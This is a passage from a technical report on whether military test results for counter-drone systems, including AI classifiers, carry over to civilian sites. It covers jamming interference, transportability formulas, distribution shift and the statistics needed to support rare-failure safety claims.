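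The obvious alternatives have their own dangers. An interceptor that lands immediately may come down on a road. One that flies home relies on its estimated position, which may be wrong if spoofing caused the problem. A good fallback therefore depends on both the site and what has failed.

Depending on its settings, a targeted drone that loses contact with its controller may hover, land, return to its starting point or continue along a stored route. A trial that counts a cut radio link as a success doesn't show where the drone went next, which may matter little on an empty range but a great deal beside a housing estate.

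The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, which covers peacetime use as well as combat, includes runtime assurance among its recommended methods. A simpler monitor watches the system as it runs and switches it to a safer behaviour when it nears a set limit. This could work well at a civilian site if someone chooses the limits and the safer behaviour for that site. A buyer should ask whether the military tests included a peacetime setting, and which fallback was active during those tests.

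### Harm from the system's own signals

A jammer can also disrupt other receivers nearby. In open space, the power a receiver picks up falls with the square of its distance from the transmitter. If a jammer must overpower the link to a drone 1,000 metres away, a receiver 100 metres away in the same direction therefore picks up 100 times as much of the jammer's power as the drone does. A jammer with a directional antenna can still disrupt receivers in its beam, but it spares most of those to the side.

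The harder-to-easier argument fails for jammers. A more powerful jammer is usually better on a battlefield because it stops drones farther away, but at a waterworks it may disturb more of the neighbours' equipment. Blocking satellite navigation to stop drones may also block the signal that keeps a nearby substation's clock accurate, and blocking a mobile-phone band because some drones use it may cut off emergency calls. Jamming also puts aircraft at risk. Lars Amdal, a Norwegian air ambulance pilot, told ESA that under jamming "all our systems go black".

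This has already caused trouble in civilian airspace. In March 2025, aircraft near Reagan National Airport in Washington received false collision warnings. According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), the FAA traced the warnings to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside the agreed frequency and filtering limits. FlightGlobal reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed a senator's account that the navy had used the same band as the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. The Secret Service disputes its role, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

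The FAA is working towards a limit on radio emissions from counter-drone systems near airports. In May 2026, its researchers measured baseline emissions while air marshals trained on such equipment (Perkins, 2026, *Mitigation Testing with Federal Air Marshal Service (FAMS)*). In July, they joined tests led by the Transportation Security Administration at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where they recorded background radio levels and the emissions of each system that could stop a drone (Healey, 2026, *TSA cUAS Testing Support*). After a second week, Perkins wrote that the work had brought the FAA closer to setting a threshold, but he gave no figure (2026, *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment*).

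A threshold would give suppliers a number to meet. At present they can say only that a system doesn't interfere. It would also make some military data more useful. A transmitter's output depends mainly on the equipment and its settings, so measurements from a military range should still hold at a waterworks if the power, antenna, frequencies and filters are the same. The waterworks would then have to calculate how much of that output reaches the nearest aircraft, phone masts and clocks. If an operator changes the settings, as the FAA says happened in Washington, the earlier measurements no longer describe what the system emits.

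### Civilian tests that use jamming

Most countries forbid almost all jamming outdoors, even for a test. Norway's Jammertest is the largest open exception. Norwegian authorities, including the defence research establishment, hold it each September around the village of Bleik on the Arctic island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the signals. It has separate areas for high-power jamming and spoofing, small jammers of the kind sold online, moving vehicles, and aircraft approaching an airport. In 2025, about 360 people from 120 organisations took part, according to ESA, which tested antennas ranging from smartphone to military grade.

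Jammertest's organisers publish the test catalogue, the schedule and the logs. They don't collect information about participants' weaknesses, so nobody can calculate how often equipment fails at the event. They want "survived Jammertest" to become a selling point, but the head of the event, Tomas Levin, told ESA that the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point. A buyer who hears that a product survived should ask which transmissions it faced, at what power, and what it did when it failed.

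The US Department of Homeland Security runs a similar series of tests for makers and operators of infrastructure equipment. According to a notice on SAM Daily (2017), the department's earlier tests found every GPS receiver vulnerable to jamming and spoofing to some degree. GPS World reported plans for a 2024 outdoor event aimed mainly at fixed infrastructure.

Four companies, the FAA, a national laboratory and a transport research centre took part in the 2025 event, which kept all signals inside cables. Cables let testers repeat a signal exactly without disturbing anyone nearby, but they bypass the antenna and any reflections from buildings. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate has also released standard test signals so that different laboratories can run the same tests on receivers. The signals are meant to support IEEE P1952, a voluntary standard that would define levels of resilience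 for navigation and timing equipment and was still in preparation in April 2026.

If the army releases the details, cable tests could confirm a military claim that a receiver keeps its position or time against a particular waveform at a particular strength. Claims about antennas that suppress a jammer from one direction need an outdoor test such as Jammertest. Tests in its vehicle and airport areas could also show what a vehicle or an aircraft does after losing navigation. Some of this testing can be done outside Norway with recordings. ESA recorded more than 100 terabytes in 2025 and can replay them to new equipment in its laboratory. Genuine, well-documented recordings are hard to get, so a NAVISP project, the *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*, began in September 2026 to build dedicated recording equipment.

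Andøya suits jamming tests because it is remote, but its remoteness also makes it a poor substitute for a city with many lawful transmitters and tall buildings. Both programmes concentrate on navigation and timing, so their results can't show that a counter-drone radar distinguishes gulls from drones.

The most useful American work for a utility may be Direct Injection, a less prominent project. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate worked with infrastructure operators on a way to test how navigation and timing faults affect equipment already in service, or a realistic copy of it. A waterworks could use this method to feed a slow timing error into a copy of its control system and see whether the pumps keep running and whether anyone notices the error.

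## Under what conditions can a result from one setting be applied to another?

When Heublein and colleagues' classifiers failed in the second Norwegian test area, nobody could tell whether the surroundings or the new types of jamming caused the failure. A buyer who wants to apply a military result to a civilian site likewise needs to know, in advance, which differences between the two places affect the outcome and whether a calculation can correct for them. The theory of transportability addresses this problem by setting out when someone can compute a result for one population or setting from a result obtained in another.

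Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a way to answer this question for experiments on people, such as medical trials. They observed that earlier writers mostly listed ways a transfer might go wrong and rarely stated the assumptions that would justify one. They thought this was partly because listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. A stated assumption is more useful to a buyer than a warning that conditions may differ, because the buyer can investigate it. For example, a waterworks can investigate whether a sensor performs as well at the reservoir as on the test range whenever radio traffic is the same.

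### Marking the differences on a diagram

The method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a counter-drone system that listens for radio links, one arrow might run from local radio traffic to the clarity of the drone's signal, and another from clarity to detection. The analyst then adds a marker, S, with an arrow to each variable whose causes may differ between the two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim call the result a selection diagram.

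Where S has no arrow to a variable, the analyst assumes that the same mechanism determines that variable in both settings. If S points only to radio traffic, the reservoir may have more transmitters than the range, but the analyst assumes that the sensor copes equally well with any given level of traffic in both places. If the seller fits a cheaper antenna, S must also point to signal clarity. If S points to every variable, the two settings have no known mechanism in common, and the test result can't be applied to the reservoir.

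Next, the analyst looks for a set of recorded conditions that, once held fixed, blocks every path from S to the outcome. If such a set exists, results within each combination of those conditions hold in both settings. Whether it exists depends on which outcome the buyer cares about. Soldiers operate the system in one setting and a lone night guard in the other, so S also points to the operator. The operator doesn't affect whether the sensor detects a drone, but does affect whether anyone stops the drone in time. One test may therefore support a figure for drones detected at the waterworks but not for drones stopped.

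### The transport formula

In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, they can take those effects from the trial and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)

- P is a probability in the test setting, and P′ is a probability at the new site.
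- y is the outcome, here that the system detects a drone.
- x is the action under test, here running the system. The notation do(x) means that the experimenters set x themselves and did not merely observe cases in which it occurred.
- z is a group of conditions, such as open country.
- The vertical bar means "given", so P(y | do(x), z) is the detection rate in the test within group z.
- P′(z) is the share of drone flights at the new site that fall into group z.
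- Σ means that the products are added up over all the groups.

Suppose a system detects 96% of drones in open country and 70% among dense radio traffic. The army flew 90% of its test flights in open country and 10% among dense radio traffic. At the waterworks, those shares are 20% and 80%.

Test: 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70% = 93.4%

Waterworks: 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 70% = 75.2%

The system works exactly as it did in the army's test, but it misses 24.8% of drones at the waterworks, nearly four times the 6.6% it missed in the test. The 93.4% detection rate that a seller might quote therefore depends on which flights the army chose as well as on the quality of the product.

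An AI model's measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses mostly cats and reports 94% accuracy, while another uses mostly dogs and reports 86%. If they reweighted their results to match the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, both would report 90.7%.

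*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) proves that this kind of reweighting correctly estimates a prediction model's error in a new setting under two conditions. The relation between inputs and outcomes must be the same in both settings, and every combination of inputs at the new site must be one that could also occur in the original data. The result holds even if the model predicts poorly. Evaluators need correct answers only from the original setting, along with a sample of conditions from the new site. The waterworks could therefore record radio traffic for a few weeks instead of flying mock attacks over its reservoir.

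A survey of ordinary traffic may give the wrong weights for hostile flights, though. A saboteur who knows that the system performs worse in dense radio traffic will choose that condition, so the waterworks should plan for 70%. The 75.2% average suits flights by hobbyists and surveyors, who don't pick their flying times to defeat the sensor.

### Choosing the groups

Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula can mislead if the groups rest on a stand-in for the real cause. They replace age with language skill, which has no effect on the treatment but varies with age. New Yorkers may be older or younger than Angelenos with the same language skill, so they may respond differently. In a drone test, "urban" could be a similar stand-in. If detection depends on radio traffic, a detection rate from an "urban" training village with a dozen transmitters doesn't apply to an urban waterworks with thousands.

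When the system itself affects the conditions at a site, the weights in the formula must describe the site with the system running. For example, a jammer adds to the radio traffic around it, and hobbyists who hear about it may fly elsewhere. A survey done before installation would miss both effects. Observations of places that already use the system can sometimes supply the right weights, but only if no hidden factor influences both which places use it and what conditions they have.

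Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the conditions into smaller groups until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each group. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the site is better than none.

### Conditions that the test never included

If a condition never occurred in the test, the formula has no detection rate to use for it. Suppose 20% of drone flights at the waterworks are in open country, 60% are among dense radio traffic and 20% are beside high-voltage lines, where the army ran no tests. The first two groups contribute 61.2 percentage points to the overall detection rate. The third could add anything from zero to 20, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 61.2% to 81.2%.

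*Transportability without positivity* (2023), a paper on public health studies, says analysts commonly narrow the claim to the conditions in the study or leave the troublesome condition out of the analysis. It proposes a third option, filling the gap with a simulation model. For the waterworks, the narrower claim would exclude flights near the power lines, and the guard would need another way to watch that side of the site. Leaving the condition out means assuming that power lines don't matter, which seems rash for a radio sensor. A simulation could work, but its model of how the lines affect the sensor needs its own evidence.

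Other test reports may cover the missing conditions with less effort. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) requires only that the studies together cover the target's conditions, even if no single study covers them all. An army trial in a city and a grid operator's trial beside power lines might together be enough, if both used the same system and counted detections the same way.

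### Causes that nobody recorded

A test may include a condition that nobody recorded. Suppose that in dense radio traffic the system detects 80% of drones in clear view and 30% of those behind buildings. In the army's test, 20% of the flights in dense radio traffic were behind buildings, so the average detection rate for that group was 70%. At the waterworks, 50% of such flights are behind buildings, so the true rate for the group is 55%. The site's overall rate is then 63.2% rather than 75.2%, and a reader could not detect the error from the army's report.

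*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) gives a rule for the size of such errors in medical trials, and the rule fits this example exactly. The error equals the effect of the unrecorded factor multiplied by the difference in how common that factor is. Here a building lowers detection by 50 percentage points, and the share of flights behind buildings differs by 30 percentage points, so the error within the group is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percentage points.

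Under the rule, a buyer can also ignore any factor that doesn't affect detection, however much it differs between the settings. The same is true of a factor that does affect detection, however strongly, if it is equally common in both settings within each recorded group.

### When the same input has a different correct answer

Both of those failures involve a change in the mix of situations. Moving a system to a new setting can also change which answer is correct. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, gives standard definitions for both kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X).

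More fog, night flights and radio noise at the new site are covariate shift, provided they don't change the correct answer for each object. The transport formula is designed for this. In concept drift, the correct answer changes even though the input looks the same. A drone that flies low and straight towards a building at the front is probably attacking, but the same model on the same path at home may be delivering a parcel. Suppose the army flew 100 such drones in a test and the system flagged 95 as threats. The testers would record 95 correct answers. If 100 identical drones bring parcels to the waterworks and the system again flags 95, it is right only about the five it did not flag. Reweighting the army's results cannot correct this, because they contain no delivery drones whose correct answer was "harmless".

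A change in the base rate, as between the military base under attack and the waterworks in the earlier false-alarm example, falls between these cases. In the paper on educational software, this is called label shift, meaning that P(Y), the frequency of each class, changes while P(X | Y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. The buyer can therefore keep the system's 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and use the new base rate to recalculate how many alarms will be true.

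That correction fails if "harmless" covers different objects at the new site. If 5% of harmless objects at the waterworks are delivery drones, and the system flags 95% of them and still flags 1% of the rest, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.7%. The guard then gets about 600 false alarms for each true one, instead of 105. A new rule for what counts as a threat can have a similar effect, even if the objects are the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes moving the threshold for a positive case as a change of concept. For example, an army might treat any unidentified drone within five kilometres as hostile, whereas a utility might worry only about those that cross its fence.

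A system can do well in several test settings and still fail in a new one. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, constructed an artificial example with two test settings and a new one. One classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in the tests but 49% in the new setting, where a cue it relied on had become pure noise. Another had error rates of 3% and 5% in the tests and 4% in the new setting, because the process behind its cue had not changed. A buyer with only the test scores would probably have chosen the first. To predict that the second would do better, the buyer would have needed to know which cue each classifier used and which processes would change.

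Sensor recordings from the new site can show whether the mix of inputs has changed, but not whether the same inputs still indicate the same outcomes. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) point out in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* that the assumption of an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes can't be tested without outcomes from the new setting. To test it, the waterworks would have to find out who was flying a sample of the drones, and why.

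### What a military test report would have to contain

An overall detection rate isn't enough for the calculation, since many combinations of group rates could produce 93.4%. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a test report must keep whatever detail a later claim will need, because an average can erase it. For the waterworks, the report must give the numbers of trials and failures in each combination of conditions. Separate tables for night flights and for dense radio traffic don't give the rate for night flights in dense radio traffic. The report needs counts as well as percentages, since a rate based on ten flights is much less certain than one based on a thousand.

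The test report also has to describe how testers measured each condition. A site surveyor can't use "dense radio traffic" without knowing the frequency bands, the signal strength and the threshold between dense and light. The report should also identify the hardware, software version and settings, and list the harmless objects by type, with the number of each that the system flagged. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, would also have evaluators name the uses and settings that their tests represent poorly. A buyer could compare that list with the site.

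Definitions of the outcome need the same care. Reynolds warns that two studies may appear to connect because they use the same word for different things. An army may count a detection when a track first appears on the screen, while the waterworks needs an alarm early enough for a guard to check a camera. The army's detection rate would then be the wrong figure for the safety claim, even if it were correctly transported to the waterworks. With a log of each flight, including times and conditions, the buyer could recount the results under its own definition.

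### Are there too many differences to list?

Critics object that the theory requires a complete and correct account of the causes at work, which is rarely available. A desert range and a city waterworks differ in heat, dust, birds, buildings, staff, maintenance and many other ways. Any diagram will leave something out, and the buildings example shows how much one omission can matter.

Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replied that researchers often know more about how two populations differ than about why people choose a treatment, which is the problem that randomised trials were designed to avoid. He also cited a mathematical result that the theory identifies the minimum assumptions needed for a transfer, so someone who rejects one must replace it with another. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a less demanding method, but it doesn't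 show that a utility has the knowledge these assumptions require. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that this knowledge may be only partly available.

A buyer with partial knowledge can still calculate a range. In the power-line example, the army's data put overall detection between 61.2% and 81.2%, if the rates for the other two groups also hold at the waterworks. The system would then meet a 60% requirement, but it might not meet a 75% one. If the waterworks needs 75%, it should fly the next test beside the power lines, because more flights in open country would not narrow the range.

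Differences that nobody has thought of require another method. The 2023 paper by Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh multiplies the odds of an outcome by a chosen factor and recalculates the result. If some unknown difference could halve or double the odds of detection in both of the original groups, the waterworks' 75.2% becomes a range of 61.5% to 85.5%. The factor can't be estimated from the data, so the buyer has to justify it. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar parameter, which gives a single answer when the two places are assumed to behave alike and the widest possible range when nothing is assumed.

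More data from the same test sites often can't show how well a system will work elsewhere. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) explains why, using two sites that differ in two ways at once. Suppose a system detects 96% of drones on a desert range without jamming and 70% in a city with jamming, and the waterworks is in a city without jamming. If neither jamming nor a city ever improves detection, the rate at the waterworks lies between 70% and 96%. A million more flights at the two original sites would not show how much of the drop came from the city, but a modest trial in a city without jamming would.

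Boyarsky and colleagues also tried their method on seven experiments with small loans, each in a different country. They hid one country's result and predicted it from the other six. For Bosnia, their strictest assumptions gave a range of 37 to 127 units of household revenue, and the hidden result was 80. For Morocco, where lending conditions were less like those elsewhere, the same assumptions gave −1,653 to 4,763, and the hidden result was 81. Even the successful Bosnian prediction depended on a strong assumption about which factors could matter most, and its range included zero once they allowed for sampling error. The width of the Moroccan range did show that the prediction was useless, which a single average would have concealed.

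Ranges of this kind are much more helpful for detection than for rare harms. Suppose the waterworks wants to claim that the system will disable fewer than one in 10,000 legitimate aircraft, but 1% of legitimate flights there are in conditions that no test included. Without further assumptions, the worst case is that the system disables every aircraft on those flights. The upper limit is then at least one in 100, a hundred times the rate in the claim, even if the system made no mistakes in the army's tests.

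## How far does the performance of AI models fall when the setting changes?

When a system meets a condition that no test included, its accuracy could in principle fall to zero or not fall at all. Researchers have measured the drop in several cases, mostly with models that recognise objects in photographs or radar images. Some models were as accurate in the new setting as before, while others went from nearly always right to mostly wrong.

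### Aircraft images from two parts of California

*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which researchers trained models to tell whether a satellite image contained an aeroplane. One set had 21,151 images from southern California, and the other had 10,849 from northern California. A model trained on the southern images lost accuracy in the north, but one trained on the northern images showed no drop in the south, despite learning from about half as many images.

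Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, reported that the southern model was about 93% accurate in the north, against a target of 98%. It got about seven images in 100 wrong, where the target allowed two. This shortfall is small compared with the radio classifiers' drop in performance in Norway, but nobody had attacked the aircraft model or moved it out of the state.

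A waterworks couldn't base a safety claim on the 93% figure. It doesn't separate missed aircraft from false alarms, and neither this study nor the later ones measured injury or damage caused by mistakes.

### Counting the combinations that are missing

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used the California images to illustrate a measure called set-difference combinatorial coverage. They adapted it from software testing, where most failures depend on one setting or on a few settings together. The measure gives the share of combinations at the new site that never occur in the old data:

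set difference = combinations at the new site but not in the old data ÷ all combinations at the new site

A result of 0 means that the old data include every combination found at the new site, and 1 means that they include none.

Suppose an army has filmed drones over open ground by day, over open ground at night, and among buildings by day. A waterworks among buildings needs protection day and night, which makes two combinations of conditions. The army never filmed among buildings at night, so the set difference is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. A checklist of single conditions would have shown no gap, because the army has some footage among buildings and some at night.

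For the California images, the researchers divided each of 12 measures of colour and brightness into three bands. They paired every band with the presence or absence of an aeroplane, which gave 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations.

| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combinations present | 60 of 72 (83%) | 67 of 72 (93%) |
| Of these, absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

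Testing the southern model in the north involved eight unfamiliar combinations, while testing the northern model in the south involved only one. All eight involved aeroplanes, for example in dark pictures or pictures with widely varying brightness. Accuracy fell in the direction with the larger gap, as expected from the measure. But there were only two directions to compare, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

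The team also tried to fix the southern model by adding northern images to its training data. They chose images with combinations of five properties that the training data lacked. Adding 146 of these images, an increase of less than 1%, raised accuracy in the north from 93% to 96%, and a slightly different selection of 157 raised it to 97%. Adding the same numbers of randomly chosen northern images raised it to 95%. Much of the gain therefore came from having some local images, and choosing them by their missing combinations added one or two percentage points. Accuracy reached 98% when the team retrained the last part of the network on most of the northern images.

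The network was tiny by today's standards, with two layers for picking out visual features and three for combining them, so its 93% figure is weak evidence of how much performance a model sold in 2026 would lose. Later studies have taken up the measure, though, and tested whether it works elsewhere.

### Later tests of the measure

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the same research group (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and then tested it on digits turned by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four properties: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dark it was, and which region it fell into when another network sorted the images by appearance. In the table below, "new" combinations of these properties appear only in the turned digits, and "lost" combinations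 appear only in the upright ones.

| Rotation | Accuracy | New combinations | Lost combinations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of new combinations, which a buyer would naturally calculate, was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees, even though accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75. Only the share of lost combinations, meaning those that were tested but never occur in the new setting, rose steadily as accuracy fell. This conflicts with the California result, where 12% of the northern combinations were lost in the move south and only 2% of the southern ones in the move north. A forecast based on lost combinations would have predicted the larger drop in the wrong direction. It's also hard to see why conditions that never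 occur at the new site should cause errors there.

The measure did better at sorting individual images. At 45 degrees, the network was right about 49% of the images whose combinations had all appeared in training and 18% of those with at least one new combination. A tester could use the measure to find hard cases. But 49% is still a large drop from 99%, so an image that passes the coverage check can still be very difficult for the model.

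The choice of properties also matters. When the team left out the appearance-based property, the link between coverage and error disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly changes how dark it is or whether it has a loop. A waterworks that recorded weather and time of day, but not the property that confuses its sensor, could likewise get a reassuring coverage result that doesn't predict the sensor's errors.

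Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, studied six public datasets, including ones on wine, rice and breast cancer. They too used lost combinations, which had tracked errors better in earlier work. To make the measure more reliable, they first transformed the data so that examples of different classes lay farther apart. In 18 comparisons, the best transformation improved the measure in ten, made no clear difference in five and made it worse in three, all with the rice data. The transformations used the correct answers for all the data, which a buyer wouldn't have for a new site. The training and test examples were also random parts of the same dataset, so the study doesn't show how the measure performs at a new site.

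Counting a combination as covered after a single example is also a problem. One faulty combination of settings may crash ordinary software every time, but a machine-learning model usually needs repeated examples of a combination to learn anything from it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination occurred in the training data. In a pilot study with several older types of model, an uneven spread of combinations sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect.

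Counting the situations in a test record can show how little it covers. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) did this with data for a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. After the researchers removed situations that were impossible or posed no danger, 76,416 combinations of conditions remained, and the data contained 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. The data wasn't collected to cover every combination, and a missing one doesn't mean the system failed. The software that does the counting also lists the missing combinations, so testers know which encounters to simulate next. For a waterworks, such a list would be more useful than the percentage.

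### Radar and targeting models

The most quoted military figure comes from an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account that the program did well in perfect conditions, but its performance fell sharply after a small change that included a new viewing angle. Military Times puts the program's accuracy at roughly 25%, while its own confidence rating was 90%.

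The 90% was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, not a score from an earlier test, so the two numbers don't measure a fall of 65 points. They also come from an official's remarks, which are weaker evidence than a published experiment. They do show that a model's confidence can stay high when its accuracy is very poor.

Armed forces use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, to recognise vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that deep networks now score about 99% under the field's standard test conditions. But MSTAR, the dataset long used for such tests, mostly offers images from two viewing angles only two degrees apart, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). The 99% score is therefore a poor guide to performance from a different height or distance.

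*ATRNet-STAR* introduced a larger dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, five kinds of scene and four viewing angles. Models trained on its simple scenes had very low accuracy on cluttered ones, and the paper suggested that the background might be interfering. The 2026 study tested this by removing the vehicles from the images and using a network to identify the missing types. The network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing, because it had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle.

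A model could get an inflated score on a military test, without anyone noticing, by recognising the place instead of the target. This can happen if an army always parks the same vehicle in the same corner of the range, or always flies the same drone over the same ridge. The model would not have those clues at a waterworks. A buyer could ask the testers to repeat the trial with the target masked out, since a high score would then be a clear sign that the model relies on the background.

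Background was only part of the problem. When the researchers removed it from the cluttered scenes, accuracy rose by eight percentage points but remained low. Vehicles also look different to radar as conditions change. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle send back the strongest echoes. As a result, images of the same vehicle may differ more, and images of different vehicles may look more alike.

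The 2026 study also measured the effect of angle. The researchers trained on 14 different sets of angles, keeping the amount of data constant, and tested each on every angle left out of training. Accuracy depended on how close the test angle was to the nearest training angle, and the number of training angles made no difference. If drone sensors behave in the same way, an army's data from 10, 15 and 20 degrees would do little to prepare a model for a camera that looks down at 45 degrees from a water tower. Data from 40 degrees alone might help more.

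Satellite photographs of aircraft gave a different result. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experiment that left certain conditions out of the training data and measured the effect of each gap. Image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. Viewing angle can therefore be critical for one sensor and unimportant for another, so a general list of risky changes won't replace a test with the sensor the buyer intends to use.

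### Do newer and larger models lose less?

There is good reason to hope that performance will fall less with a foundation model, which developers train on a very large and varied collection of data before adapting it to particular tasks. Those data probably cover more of a new site's conditions than data from one desert range. The model may recognise a heron or a construction crane without any local training.

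There is more reason to expect models to adapt to a new setting when they use ordinary photographs than when they use radar or radio signals. According to the review of radar research, features learned from photographs may not capture how objects scatter radar, which can limit a model's ability to adapt to new targets and sensors. The review also notes that models trained under standard conditions still often perform worse when the angle, the target's configuration or the sensor changes.

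A larger dataset doesn't reliably make a model more robust. In the California study, the model trained on twice as many pictures did worse. A seller who says that a new model is more robust should be able to support the claim with scores from several unfamiliar places, including at least one that resembles the buyer's site, rather than with the number of parameters or training images.

### Predicting the loss without correct answers

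It would be much cheaper for a waterworks if it could estimate the loss from its own sensor recordings, before anyone had worked out what each object was. Theory offers an upper limit, which Cody, Adams and colleagues used in the California project:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the settings + a constant

The distance can be estimated from images alone. In the California project, northern aeroplanes that the model missed tended to lie farther from the southern ones than those it recognised. But the constant, which depends partly on the model's complexity, can be large. If the old error is 2%, the distance is 10 percentage points and the constant is 40 points, they add up to a limit of 52%, so the new error could be anything up to that, which is too wide a range to help someone decide whether to switch on a jammer.

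Other methods produce an estimate instead of a limit. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines a model's confidence in its answers with how widely those answers are spread across the classes. Both signals could mislead at a waterworks. The Air Force program gave wrong answers with high confidence, and at a site where nearly every object is harmless, a correct model would give nearly the same answer every time.

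*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) predicts a model's accuracy on new data using earlier cases in which models were applied to new data and their true accuracy was known. It measures how far the data had shifted in each case and learns to predict accuracy from the shift. A new case requires only unlabelled data, though labelling a few examples can improve the prediction. The approach is sensible if the earlier cases resemble the new one. For counter-drone systems, those cases would be earlier moves from military to civilian sites, with accuracy measured after each move.

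*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's accuracy when the setting changes. It criticises methods that rely only on the outputs of the model being evaluated, because a change of setting amplifies that model's biases. The proposed method combines that model's predictions with those of a foundation model, giving more weight to the more confident model, and estimates accuracy from how often the original predictions match the combined ones. In tests on a range of datasets, this approach predicted accuracy better than earlier methods did.

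A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both mistake delivery drones for attack drones, they agree, so the estimated accuracy is high even though their answers are wrong.

Checking even a few of the system's decisions by hand at the site can reveal a large drop in accuracy. Out of 20 decisions, a system that is right 90% of the time would get about 18 right, and one that is right 25% of the time would get about five. Detecting a smaller drop, such as from 98% to 93%, would take a few hundred checks.

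## How much safety can the number of military trials support?

A few hundred checks can show that a system is less accurate at a new site, but some safety claims concern much rarer mistakes, such as jamming an air ambulance. Safety engineers often state such claims as a failure rate per demand, where a demand is one occasion when the system has to act or decide. Even if the system never failed in trials, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the results can support.

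### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share p of demands, and the trials are independent of one another, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without that complication, its risk could still be as high as 1%. The paper gave the rule for more than 30 patients because it becomes inaccurate for small numbers.

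A system with a true rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. This doesn't imply a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one flight every ten minutes, day and night, that would take nearly seven months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a system that fails once in 20,000 demands, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing that this system meets the limit would take about 77,000 trials, according to a formula Wiesbrock gives for tests with some failures.

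A yearly limit can be far more demanding. Suppose 1,000 legitimate aircraft pass the waterworks each year, and the manager wants the yearly chance of disabling any of them to be below one in 10,000. The rate per flight must then be below one in ten million. Showing this would take about 30 million trials, all involving legitimate aircraft.

### Published tests are much smaller

The U.S. Army's *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* describes a June 2024 event as the Army's most challenging test of its kind to date. Testers launched more than 40 target drones at a defended area. If a system stopped 40 out of 40 drones, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 7%.

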